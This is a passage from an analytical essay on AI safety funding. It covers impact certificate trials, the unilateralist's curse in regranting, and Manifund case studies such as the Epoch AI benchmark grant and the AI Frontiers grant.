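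Optimism could pay on this scale because it had issued the tokens itself and wanted to attract developers to its network, whereas an AI safety foundation would have to spend money that could otherwise go to grants. Optimism's experience is good evidence about how groups of voters behave, but it provides little evidence about whether philanthropists would buy past work.

### Which trials paid for AI safety work

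Very little of the money in these trials went to AI safety. The purchases Christiano and Grace announced in their first round were for other things, and the mini-grants were for forecasting. Optimism paid for software and education related to its own network. The AI Worldviews Contest was about AI, but the essays with certificates did not win prizes.

The 2024 market came closest to a trial in AI safety. Alexander had said that he would leave many AI safety applications to the market because he found them hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest. He also said that Manifund would screen out projects that might do serious harm. *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, a public prediction market on Manifold, lists the first year of AI Safety Tokyo, a local community group, among the projects that succeeded in raising money. Three others had a weaker connection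 to AI safety: a public test of whether people can tell AI models from humans; a set of videos, one of which was to be about AI risk; and a plan to give away copies of the rationality novel in Bangalore, which its supporters hoped would interest readers in alignment.

Investors therefore paid for some AI safety work, but no final buyer is known to have bought a certificate for any of it.

### Why Manifund chose regranting

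Although Manifund called certificates its most exciting project, by the end of 2023 it had sent projects about $2.01 million through grants and $45,000 through certificates. The difference came mostly from the regranting programme's anonymous donor, who already liked the FTX Future Fund's scheme and wanted to pay for something similar. Manifund was waiting for the mini-grant projects to finish, and it could reuse the website and payment system it had built for them.

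The team also saw regranting as a way to return to certificates, hoping that regrantors would later become investors and their grantees would become founders. The 2024 market drew on this idea when it gave volunteers $500 each, but the larger regrantors had little reason to switch to certificates. They could already fund work they believed in without judging what a share was worth or whether anyone would buy it.

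Manifund attributed the slow progress to the need to recruit final buyers, investors and founders at the same time and teach all of them how a certificate market works. A regranting programme can start with one donor and a few regrantors. Manifund found final buyers the hardest to recruit, because most donors think of their money as paying for future work. It also learned slowly from each trial, since projects took months to finish and participants sent few updates.

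By the spring of 2024, after three more trials, Manifund had become less excited about certificates. It wrote that investors were hard to attract and that it had not found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. At the same time, it was renewing its AI safety regranting programme with about $1.6 million for six regrantors. The anonymous donor had judged halfway through the first year that the regrants were somewhat better than expected.

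These results don't show how much was due to the mechanism and how much to the small size of the trials. A person who invests $500, or even $4,000, in a project has little reason to spend days investigating it, whatever the return. Manifund knew this, and in its 2023 application to Open Philanthropy it asked to run a much larger trial. One possible subject was a large yearly prize for AI safety, which Manifund thought would need a wealthy funder.

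No such trial has followed. In July 2026, Manifund's list of impact-market rounds included none after 2024 that seems to have used certificates with investors, and Manifund listed ACX Grants 2025 among its ordinary causes. Optimism has paused its rounds. The purchase agreements that Manifund now offers donors involve no investors.

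## Objections to impact certificates: buyers, counterfactuals and harmful projects

Even a market much larger than the trials would face three objections. Final buyers may never turn up, or they may pay for work that would have happened without them. The chance of selling to them may also lead investors to finance projects that do more harm than good.

### Why a funder would buy past results

Investors can trade certificates among themselves, but the price depends on a buyer eventually wanting to keep one. A philanthropic funder has little reason to be that buyer. In the earlier example of a tool that tests AI models, the tool already works when the foundation pays its $60,000, so the payment helps only by making investors more willing to back the next project. Every funder in the field benefits from that, so each can leave the buying to others, much as in funder chicken. The foundation could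 instead spend the $60,000 on six new $10,000 grants.

Supporters reply that buying results saves work. Drescher's team, Impact Markets, argued that a funder whose grants succeed one time in ten would have only a tenth as much to evaluate if it bought results instead. That assumes nobody asks for payment for a failed or doubtful project. In the forecasting mini-grants, the judges had to value all 18 projects.

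Large foundations may have other reasons to hesitate. In *Impact Markets*, Alexander noted that governments might find it odd for a charity to pay large sums to venture capitalists, and he knew of no legal precedent. He also worried that investors with millions at stake would try to influence the foundations, as defence contractors do with the US military, though he found it hard to imagine this working on the big foundations of 2022.

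Investors will pay more if the buyer makes a firm commitment. In the tool example, doubts about the foundation cut the expected sale price to $12,000. An investor who wants a 50 per cent return would then pay at most $8,000, which does not cover the team's costs. If the foundation puts the $60,000 in escrow, the investor can pay $12,000 again.

The buyers in the 2024 ACX Grants market had ample money but made only weak commitments. Manifund put the five buyers' combined giving at roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, which is at least 100 times what investors put in. However, under Manifold Markets' pitch, each buyer could choose its valuations after reading about the results. The pitch only recommended that buyers write up in advance how they would value projects and how much they expected to pay.

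Alexander discusses several ways to make prices easier to predict. A funder could publish what it would have paid after the fact for each of its past grants. It could announce a fixed rate, such as $1,000 for every life saved, or have a staff member quote prices to investors who ask. It could also use Buterin's idea of announcing a value for the whole project and buying any share at that valuation, which would stop it from playing investors off against each other. Fixed rates reassure investors the most, but they encourage founders to do the least that qualifies, such as teaching many people very briefly if a funder pays $500 for each person educated about rationality.

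A commitment also depends on how well it defines success. The foundation can say in advance what a working test for a particular fault would do, but not what an important insight into AI alignment would do. Where it can define the result, it may not need certificates. Manifund suggests that donors offer purchase agreements, or similar promises called advance market commitments, for well-defined AI safety work. A team with such a contract could raise money against it from an ordinary investor, without anyone having to settle who owns the credit.

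Prizes also assure people that a buyer exists, but they give nobody money to start. Entrants could raise that money by selling shares in the prize, though few entrants in the AI Worldviews Contest wanted to sell. For open-ended research, a funder would probably have to build a reputation by paying for good work year after year. Alexander thought this would work but would be slow and would reward many projects that did not need the money. The objection therefore holds for much of AI safety research. Binding commitments answer it mainly where a purchase agreement would be simpler.

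### Work that would have happened anyway

Suppose a foundation buys certificates for ten working tools at $60,000 each, and the teams would have built six of them even if they couldn't sell certificates. The foundation has spent $600,000 to get four additional tools, or $150,000 each, and it can't tell which four they are.

Ordinary grants can also fund projects that would have gone ahead anyway, since applicants have every reason to say that they need the money. The objection counts against certificates only if such projects make up a larger share of what buyers fund. That seems likely, because a buyer of finished work also hears from people who managed without funding. The buyer could consider only certificates that teams sold to investors before starting. An early sale is some evidence that a team needed money, though the team might have sold simply to take an early profit. The rule would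 also have excluded the Base Rate Times, whose founder could not find an investor and paid for it himself.

### Three claims to one result

Counterfactual impact is also hard to add up. Suppose the testing tool needed the team's work, the investor's $12,000 and the foundation's promise to buy. The team, the investor and the foundation can then each truthfully claim to have made a $60,000 difference.

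| | Difference each made | Credit each holds after both sales | Money gained or spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | $60,000 | $0 | +$2,000 |
| Investor | $60,000 | $0 | +$48,000 |
| Foundation | $60,000 | $60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Total | $180,000 | $60,000 | −$10,000 |

The claims in the first column add up to three times the value of the tool, which can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the tool will be produced only if three altruists each give up something that would have done $25,000 of good elsewhere. If each assumes the other two will take part, each compares $60,000 with $25,000 and agrees. Together they give up $75,000 of good to produce $60,000.

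Certificates deal with this by keeping a single account of the credit, which passes from the team to the investor and then to the foundation. The last column adds up to the $10,000 the work cost, so readers can compare the foundation's $60,000 credit with real spending.

Certificates account for impact correctly only if sellers give up their claims to it. Christiano and Grace (2015) argue in *Losing a certificate* that people should treat the loss of a certificate as if it undid the good the project did. Otherwise, an altruistic team that had already built a tool would see any payment as free money. The team might sell the certificate for $500, and the buyer would record $60,000 of good although nothing further had happened. A team that follows the rule will sell only if it can use the money to do at least as much good again.

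The rule also partly addresses the worry about work that would have happened anyway. If an altruistic team would have built the tool regardless and sells the certificate for $60,000, the money goes to another good project. The foundation still funds new work, but the team chooses it. If the seller is a profit-seeking investor, the money may leave philanthropy. The 2024 market prevented this by using charitable dollars.

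Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Implicit causal accounting vs. Explicit causal accounting*, thought that explicitly dividing credit for a project could improve incentives for organisations and volunteers, but might also reduce the amount of altruistic work. A volunteer who feels responsible for a whole project might do less after learning that their share of the credit is a tenth.

Certificates can therefore prevent double counting among people who accept the rule. They can't stop an earlier donor who never joined the market from claiming credit for the same tool, or help the foundation estimate whether the team would have built it anyway.

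### Why a harmful project can attract investors

The objection about harm is the most serious for AI safety. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) that certificates reward success without punishing harm, because their price can't fall below zero. They think Ryan Carey was probably the first to point this out.

The table shows the earlier example of a harmful project, in which an investor pays the full $20,000 cost in return for the whole certificate.

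| | Goes well (50%) | Goes badly (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the world | +$100,000 | −$300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Sale of the certificate | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Investor's profit | +$80,000 | −$20,000 | +$30,000 |

The investor would make the same profit if the possible harm were $300 million. An ordinary grant to a harmful project requires at least one funder who wrongly thinks the project is good. Here, the investor and the founder can both know that the project is harmful on average and still profit.

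Short selling does not correct the price of a harmful project's certificate. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $1 million to a buyer later, its certificate is worth $100,000 today, however much damage the project might do. Anyone who sells it short for less than that will lose money on average. The discussion under the post applies the same reasoning hypothetically to OpenAI. Even if everyone had expected the company to do harm when it started, a 10 per cent chance that somebody would later pay $1 billion for its certificates would have made them worth about $100 million.

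Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were most concerned about work on human-made risks, such as those from AI and engineered viruses. A project in these fields can spread dangerous information, speed up the development of powerful AI or intensify competition between AI companies. Such harm may be hard to recognise even years later.

Some commenters replied that ordinary business has the same problem, since shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested. That is true, but a harmful business usually has to keep operating to do much damage, and its victims can sue, whereas someone can publish a dangerous idea in one day and nobody can undo it.

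The Impact Markets team pointed out that prizes also reward success without punishing failure, and that long-running prizes do not seem to routinely cause catastrophes. Ofer replied that nobody was yet paying for past work on these risks on a large scale, so a new market could create an incentive that did not exist before. Drescher, trying to spell out Ofer's case, added that judges who award a prize within a month have seen few of the consequences, so they are still judging roughly what people could have expected at the start. Ofer did not endorse her version, but the point is a good one, because the result depends more on luck the longer a buyer waits.

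Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post goes further than advising final buyers to take possible harm into account, which is how Alexander summarises it. They thought, without great confidence, that launching impact markets at that time would do more harm than good, and that nobody should do so without at least a weak consensus among effective altruists. They also wanted funders to refuse to buy certificates for the work of setting up these markets, because founders who hoped to sell such certificates would have a reason to overlook the dangers.

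### Paying only for good bets

A buyer who correctly applied Drescher's rule of attributed impact would pay nothing for the project in the table, even if it went well. But once the buyer knows that it went well, the original risk looks smaller. A buyer who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent, when it was really 50, will think the project's expected value was $20,000. If buyers pay for the actual result whenever they think the expected value was positive, they will pay for this project if they put the chance of harm below 25 per cent.

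The stricter version, in which the buyer never pays more than the expected value at the start, is safer. The investor needs at least $40,000 to break even, and the buyer would pay that only if they thought the original chance of harm was 15 per cent or less. But this version also makes many worthwhile long shots unprofitable, as the earlier example of the testing tool showed.

Either version works only if buyers use it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect many to follow a simpler rule, such as buying whatever impact they like. Careful buyers can't correct the price by staying away, because the certificate goes to whoever pays most. Suppose each buyer has a 5 per cent chance of paying $100,000 for the harmful project after it goes well. With one buyer, the certificate's expected price at the start is $2,500, and no investor will fund the project. If there are ten buyers who decide independently,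 the chance that at least one will pay is about 40 per cent, and the expected price rises to about $20,000, which covers the cost.

Solving the final-buyer problem therefore makes the harm problem worse. Alexander wanted many independent buyers so that investors would not depend on any one of them, but each new buyer is another chance to sell a certificate for a dangerous project. If people could sell certificates for recruiting buyers, they could even make money by recruiting careless ones.

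### Deposits and insurance

Another reply, proposed by a commenter on the post, is to have participants put down a deposit, which the funder would destroy if it judged the project harmful. In the example, a deposit of more than $60,000 would turn the investor's average profit of $30,000 into a loss. That is just a fifth of the possible harm, but it is enough only if the funder always notices the harm. If the funder notices it one time in four, the deposit has to be more than $240,000. Most founders could not afford that, including many with good projects.

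Insurance would spread the cost. Founders would have to buy a policy covering the full harm, and a trusted board would decide afterwards how much harm a project had done. The board would have to judge only the projects that went wrong, and insurers would predict the risks. A fair premium for the project in the table would be $150,000, so nobody would start it. A better project, with a 90 per cent chance of the same benefit and a 10 per cent chance of the same harm, would need a premium of $30,000 and would still make an average profit of $40,000.

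This is the most elegant reply, and it could work for moderate harms that a board can measure within a few years. Founders would have to buy the policy before starting, when many have no plans to sell a certificate. Insurance doesn't work for the disasters that most concern AI safety, since no insurer could pay for one and perhaps nobody would be left to claim. Insurers also have no experience on which to base a price for such events. Another commenter noted that the most optimistic insurer would offer the lowest premium, and might be wrong.

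### Screening and closed markets

The organiser of a market can also refuse to list dangerous projects. Alexander had avoided AI safety and effective altruism movement-building in earlier rounds because he understood them to be especially risky. He allowed them in the 2024 market but, according to the archive page *Impact market*, planned to supplement the screening by encouraging buyers not to pay for anything that could have caused harm.

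Screening projects for harm requires some of the forecasting that certificates were meant to leave to investors. Alexander thinks it is easier to spot possible bad effects than to predict success, which is probably true of most charity. Ofer doubts that anyone can reliably spot them in work on catastrophic risks, where an attempt to prevent a disaster often has some chance of causing one. Public warnings from outsiders would be of limited help, because people are reluctant to criticise each other's projects and a warning can draw attention to a dangerous idea.

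The Impact Markets team relied on control of its own site, which let it delete certificates, hide new ones until somebody approved them, limit resale and shut the market down. It also preferred papers and articles to projects such as starting an organisation, because a certificate for an organisation might cover almost anything it did later. These precautions are sensible, but a market on a public blockchain might have no one able to shut it down. Even a team with that power would find it hard to use, because shutting down would wipe out the investments of people who had followed the rules.

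Ofer proposed comparing a certificate market with the grants it replaces. Suppose funders pledge $10 million to buy certificates in five years. Some projects then attract investors, while others lose the grants that the money would have paid for. The projects that lose grants are ones a funder thought good on balance, but those that attract investors include some that no funder would have supported, because funders missed them or because they were dangerous. He tentatively thought the exchange would be harmful without safeguards. One commenter, who expected large benefits from better funding of public goods in general, suggested keeping certificates but excluding projects on catastrophic risks. This would remove most of the danger, but also most of the AI safety work that certificates might fund.

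## Preventing harmful or self-interested grants when many people can approve them

Impact certificates can reward investors for backing a project they know is harmful. With regranting, a harmful project can get funded even if every regrantor is honest and careful, because only one of them has to misjudge it.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want to serve the common good and can each take some action alone. Each person goes ahead if they estimate that the action's value is positive. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone overestimates the value enough to act. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.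 The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, N judges consider a project whose true value is V. Each judge sees V plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If V is negative, the chance that a particular judge thinks the project is good is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The model assumes that every judge considers the project without consulting the others, that their errors are independent, and that one approval is enough to fund it. It also assumes that the project's value doesn't depend on who funds it. The errors average zero, so no judge is biased towards funding, but the group is because its most optimistic member decides.

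Suppose a project is truly worth −1 and the judges' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A judge funds the project only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. At least one of five judges funds it 58 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten does so 82 per cent of the time. Requiring two approvals from the five judges lowers the chance of funding from 58 to 18 per cent.

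The risk that someone approves a harmful grant depends on how many regrantors consider the proposal, which may be far fewer than the number with budgets. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors were anonymous, so applicants could not easily ask one after another. On Manifund, any regrantor can see a posted project, so one can still fund a proposal that several others have silently passed over.

### When extra judges help

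Having more judges also makes it less likely that a good project is turned down. A single judge wrongly rejects a project truly worth +1 16 per cent of the time, but all five reject it only about once in 10,000 times. Finding projects that others miss is the main purpose of regranting, so whether the extra judges are worth having depends on the proposals they see.

Suppose 100 proposals arrive, and value is measured in units of the cost of one grant. Eighty of the projects are good and worth +1 each. The other 20 are useless and worth −1 each, because funding them wastes the money. In a second case, ten of those 20 also do damage and are worth −10 each, but the judges cannot see most of the damage and still rate them at −1.

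| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Net value, 20 useless | Net value, 10 useless and 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 84% | 16% | 64 | 50 |
| Any one of five | 99.99% | 58% | 68 | 16 |
| Any two of five | 99.7% | 18% | 76 | 60 |
| Any three of five | 97% | 3% | 77 | 74 |
| Five average their estimates | 99% | 1% | 79 | 78 |

Five regrantors who each act alone do slightly better than one if the bad projects are only useless, but much worse if half of them are harmful. In this example, two harmful projects among the 100 proposals are enough to make the five worse than a single judge. A regrantor's budget limits how much money they can waste, but not how much damage a funded project can do.

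Requiring two approvals keeps almost all the benefit of having five judges while funding bad projects about as often as one judge would. But all five judges have to look at all 100 proposals, and the table doesn't include the time this takes. A regranting programme saves time because most regrantors never see most projects.

Requiring too many approvals creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. If any one of five judges can block a project worth +1, it goes ahead only 42 per cent of the time. A central funder is exposed to this error when an investigator, a reviewer, a manager and senior leadership must all agree to a grant, although people who discuss a grant together rarely judge it independently.

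### Shared mistakes and visible opinions

Regrantors in AI safety often know each other, read the same research and have worked for the same organisations, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five funds the project worth −1 falls from 58 to about 41 per cent. With perfect correlation it would be 16 per cent, the same as with a single judge.

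Correlation weakens the curse, but it also makes extra judges less useful. At the same correlation of 0.5, all five miss a good project about 1.5 per cent of the time, 150 times as often as independent judges would. Requiring two approvals also protects less well than it would with independent judges, and lets through 21 per cent of bad projects. Averaging the five estimates lets through about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for independent judges. A funder that wants regrantors to check each other therefore needs people who make different mistakes, and who for the same reason will find different projects.

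Judges who can see one another's opinions may do better or worse, depending on which opinions they see. If all five share their honest estimates before deciding, their results can come close to those in the last row of the table. On a public platform, however, a regrantor who approves a project usually gives reasons, while one who rejects it may write nothing. Later regrantors see the favourable opinions and have to guess at the unfavourable ones. If a second regrantor approves mainly because the first did, a rule requiring two approvals adds no protection, and the chance of funding the bad project returns to 58 per cent.

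A programme could reduce this problem by asking the second judge for a score before showing them the first judge's reasons. It could also ask regrantors to record the projects they reject, with a short explanation that other regrantors can see. Each record would take a few minutes and give the next regrantor information that isn't in the public comments.

### How much the curse matters

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest that people do this by sharing their information, adjusting their own estimates, or keeping their estimates and letting the group decide.

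To adjust an estimate, a judge imagines being the only one who wants to fund the project. The others must then have rated it lower, so the judge's own estimate is probably too high. The paper calculates that, when project values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the bar should be 0.54 higher for two judges and 1 higher for four. With that bar, four judges fund the project worth −1 about 9 per cent of the time, down from about 50, and still fund a project worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time.

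*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who discuss the unilateralist's curse often forget that individuals can take others' silence into account. In its example, 15 people could each publish a risky paper, and each person's impression of whether publication would be good is right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone allows for the others' silence, a person with a favourable impression should publish only about 15 per cent of the time. A harmful paper would then still come out about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their first impression, and a useful paper would go unpublished about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

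The post also cites research showing that firms bidding in federal auctions adjust for a similar effect, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize's value. Regrantors probably learn to adjust more slowly than bidders, because a firm finds out what the prize was worth, whereas a regrantor may never learn whether a grant did harm.

Another approach is to let one person decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though it wouldn't protect against that person's own mistakes. A donor lottery works in much the same way within its pool. A regranting programme could similarly give each regrantor sole responsibility for a subject, though applicants rejected by their regrantor couldn't apply to another.

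Another suggestion is that each grantmaker imagine how the others would vote and fund a project only if a majority would approve. Without an actual vote, grantmakers may mistake hesitation for disapproval, as central funders do when they ask why nobody else has funded a project.

The strongest objection to the principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it might have done more harm than good if people had always followed it, because lone dissenters started much of what people now regard as progress. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures towards conformity may have kept dissenters too rare, so that the curse happened to push in a useful direction. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on their admission. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already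 conform enough, without thinking about it, to cancel out the curse.

Whether it helps to let more people approve grants depends on how cautious the existing funders are. If central funders reject many good projects for being unusual or potentially embarrassing, regrantors who act alone move the field closer to the right amount of risk. If central funders already approve most projects worth funding, the additional approvals will go disproportionately to bad ones. Supporters of regranting usually argue that central funders are too cautious, and they may be right about small research projects, where a mistake mostly wastes money.

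Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often already handle the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find the dangers. He argues that the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

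His argument suggests treating grants differently depending on whether a later check follows. A $5,000 grant to find out whether a research idea is workable resembles the early drug test, since other funders will examine the project before it grows. A grant to publish a method for making AI systems more capable has no later check, because nobody can withdraw the method once it is public.

### What the programmes check

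The three largest experiments with independent approval in AI safety use different safeguards.

| Programme | Who can stop a grant | What others can see | What it catches best | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Staff, before payment | Some grants, but no regrantors' names | Obvious dangers and disclosed conflicts | Conflicts that nobody disclosed |
| Manifund | Staff, before the recipient withdraws money | Almost everything, including reasons | Conflicts and weak reasoning that readers notice | Dangers in confidential work |
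| Lightcone Commons | Nobody, though its own staff can decline to make the payment | Most evaluations, for participants | Fraud, and mistakes that other participants point out | Harm that a determined funder accepts |

Screeners such as the staff of the FTX Future Fund protect well against harmful grants if they judge independently and strictly. In the example of five regrantors who can each fund a project worth −1, a screener who is as accurate as the regrantors and blocks anything that looks negative reduces the chance of funding it from 58 to 9 per cent, but also blocks 16 per cent of projects worth +1. A deferential screener who blocks only projects that look worse than −1 would stop half of the bad grants, leaving a 29 per cent chance, and block about 2 per cent of the good ones.

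Manifund's staff defer strongly to regrantors, which makes them closer to the deferential screener. Publishing the regrantor's reasons and the recipient's plans is a stronger protection, because readers who know the field may spot a relationship or a danger that the staff did not know about. But many readers will comment only after the regrantor has committed the money.

Lightcone Commons has no veto because Habryka wants people with very different views to cooperate. A funder can pay through the platform's nonprofit or its company, and either may refuse. A refusal doesn't stop the grant, because the funder can still pay from a personal bank account or a donor-advised fund.

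The platform does limit harm in other ways. A project that only one funder wants gets no subsidy from the others. The shared rankings also show when an evaluator ranks a project low that others like. Evaluators can comment on each other's work and record debates about it, although they may limit who can read their assessments of particular projects.

Conflicts of interest are harder for Lightcone Commons to avoid. The evaluators confirmed at its launch included the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an executive of the research group Epoch AI, and Habryka himself. People with this much experience usually work for organisations that need funding. The launch announcement gives no rule for evaluators who want to recommend their own employer. Evaluators can also use pseudonyms, which could hide such a connection from most participants. Habryka would often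 know about it, because he personally selects evaluators unless a funder brings one.

### A confidential benchmark at Epoch AI

In January 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, granted $200,000 from his Manifund budget to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark, a set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* describes the project only briefly because Epoch wanted confidentiality. Aschenbrenner argued that better benchmarks would inform policymakers and help people forecast when AI would reach important capabilities, such as automating AI research.

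Chen approved the grant. He wrote that the description was less detailed than Manifund preferred, but thought it reasonable that Epoch did not want competitors to copy its work. He added that Manifund would gladly support Epoch's general work anyway, and that it gives its AI safety regrantors "considerable deference".

Three months later, Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, reviewed its past regrants in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and included this one among three that were less suitable. He feared that the benchmark might speed up AI capabilities. AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, and a good benchmark can supply such tasks. He pointed to FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned it and had sole access to it, except for a set of problems held back for testing.

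Richardson called his opinions low-confidence and acknowledged that people disagree about whether faster AI progress is harmful. He also couldn't tell whether this benchmark would have the same problem, because the public description did not explain what it measured or who would own it. Manifund usually protects against bad grants by letting readers check a regrantor's reasoning, but the missing details weakened that protection for a grant that particularly needed it. Manifund's rules directed such grants to other funders.

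The curse model applies well to the question of how valuable Epoch's benchmark is. Aschenbrenner and Richardson disagreed about whether the same feature, its precise measure of AI progress, would do more good than harm. A rule requiring a second approval might not have stopped the grant, since Chen supported Epoch's work in general. Ryan Kidd, another regrantor, also replied to a critic on Manifund that funding Epoch this way would reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

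Epoch AI might have paid for the pilot from its general funds without the regrant, in which case the regrant made neither the benefit nor the harm much more likely. Epoch's *Support Us* lists two larger donations from the same month, $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah, both for general support. Aschenbrenner noted that Epoch had no other funding for this project, and Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch's leaders and earlier funders valued it less than their other work.

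Aschenbrenner declared no conflicts of interest. In the project description on the public page, however, an unnamed author writes in the first person about helping to mentor the pilot. Readers can't tell whether this mentor was on Epoch's staff, an outside adviser or the regrantor. Asking regrantors about future roles in the project, as well as existing relationships, would have settled this.

Manifund then asked Epoch's co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, to become a regrantor. In April 2025 he announced that he was leaving to lead Mechanize, a startup that aimed to fully automate all work (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* criticises the choice of a regrantor who left Epoch to start a company working on AI capabilities. Besiroglu seems not to have used his budget, so it did no evident harm.

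This concern was about who should have a budget at all, so checks on individual grants would not have addressed it. Manifund had chosen several of its 2025 regrantors from its past grantees, including people from Epoch and Apollo Research. Manifund knows the work of people it has funded, but choosing them makes shared mistakes and personal connections more likely.

### A regrantor's own project

The other disputed regrant raises a question of self-interest. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gave $250,000 from his Manifund budget to a publishing platform that CAIS was setting up. The platform, first called AI Safety & Society, launched in April 2025 as AI Frontiers, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. The money was for marketing and salaries for writers, an editor and a project manager.

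Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety* lists Hendrycks on the project's team. Under conflicts of interest, he wrote only "I will be advising this project." Readers could easily find the connection, since the same page gives his position at CAIS. Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects and promises to examine such grants more closely. The page has no comment from Manifund's staff, so outsiders cannot tell what the closer examination involved.

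Richardson thought the project was promising and the grant a reasonable use of money, but he objected to using a regranting budget for it. Donors who value the work of CAIS can give to it directly, and those who value Hendrycks's judgment of other people's projects get nothing from a grant to his own. Richardson wanted Manifund to treat such grants with more scepticism, but not to forbid them.

Hendrycks disputed the review's inclusion of AI Frontiers, noting that it had been running for only a couple of weeks. He said his earlier regrant for the WMDP benchmark, which tests AI models for knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, would be a better example because it had similar characteristics and more time to prove itself. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* later included that $190,000 grant among its greatest successes.

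His reply is a good answer to the claim that grants close to a regrantor's own work are usually wasteful. It doesn't fully answer Richardson, who was not predicting that AI Frontiers would fail. Even if both projects succeeded, donors could still reasonably ask whether Hendrycks had compared them with the best projects elsewhere, and he was badly placed to do so impartially.

Kidd handled a conflict differently when he supported a proposal to analyse the impact of AI safety organisations. He had connections in the field the analysis would cover, as co-director of MATS and an adviser to several other projects. He listed these on Manifund and paid for only part of the project, partly to reduce the conflict. The project then needed another donor to reach its full budget, so someone else had to judge it too.

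### Choosing which grants need a second judge

A programme could require a second approval only for grants to a regrantor's own organisation, grants that might help people build more capable or more dangerous systems, and grants above a fixed size. The first and third kinds are easy to identify without judging the project. Requiring a second approval for every grant would make regranting much slower and wouldn't make sense for a student's conference trip. Chen noticed that the weaker regrants in Richardson's review tended to be for $100,000 or more, to come from a single very busy regrantor, and to go to established organisations that already had plenty of money.

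Regrantors cannot reliably identify dangerous projects, since someone who underestimates a project's danger will also see less need to report it. Staff would have to identify them, or ask a specialist who is willing to read confidential plans. For the Epoch grant, a specialist could have checked who would own the benchmark and whether AI companies could train on it, then published a conclusion without the details.

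The second judge should not work at the regrantor's organisation or depend on the regrantor for money, and should be able to reject a grant without writing publicly about its dangers. Epoch and AI Frontiers might well have passed this review, but before the money went out it would have given donors an independent opinion on Epoch's possible harm and on Hendrycks's choice of his own project.

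## Checking whether past regrants turned out well

Manifund has reviewed its own regrants twice. In April 2025 Richardson discussed three favourites and three that suited the programme less well. By August 2026 Manifund had published a list of its greatest successes as part of a fundraising appeal. An organisation raising funds has an incentive to choose flattering cases, but the reviews include sums, dates and regrantors' names, so an outsider can check much of the information in them.

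### The successes Manifund names

The 2026 list has six entries. One of them covers separate grants to Neuronpedia and to the researcher Joseph Bloom, who later worked together.

| Recipient | Regrants | Earlier funding | Later funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | None secured | About $455,000 from SFF that autumn, $3.5 million from Coefficient in 2025 |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | None | LTFF, SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and an OpenAI grant programme |
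| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | None reported | A job at AISI |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | About $2 million | About $20 million in 2026, by Manifund's estimate |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | No outside funding | Emergent Ventures (a grant programme run by Tyler Cowen), Macroscopic and Coefficient |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | None reported | More than $2 million for Eleos AI |
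| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | None reported | None reported |

The smallest grants make the best case for regranting. Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, was applying for jobs when Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of his time. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which evaluated the welfare of Claude Opus 4. It was the first welfare evaluation of a leading model that an AI company had officially commissioned. Long might have founded Eleos without the grant, but he called it "absolutely clutch" in his final report, and it was small enough to be worthwhile even if it only slightly raised the odds.

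Neuronpedia began as a proposal for a game and became a set of open-source tools that researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use to study how AI models work internally. A reviewer who compared the result with the proposal might have called the grant a failure. Bloom had worked independently for six months, and a $25,000 grant paid for six more. In that time he released SAE Lens, a software library for the same kind of research, and worked with DeepMind. Both grants fit Manifund's (2025) advice to its regrantors to fund people rather than projects.

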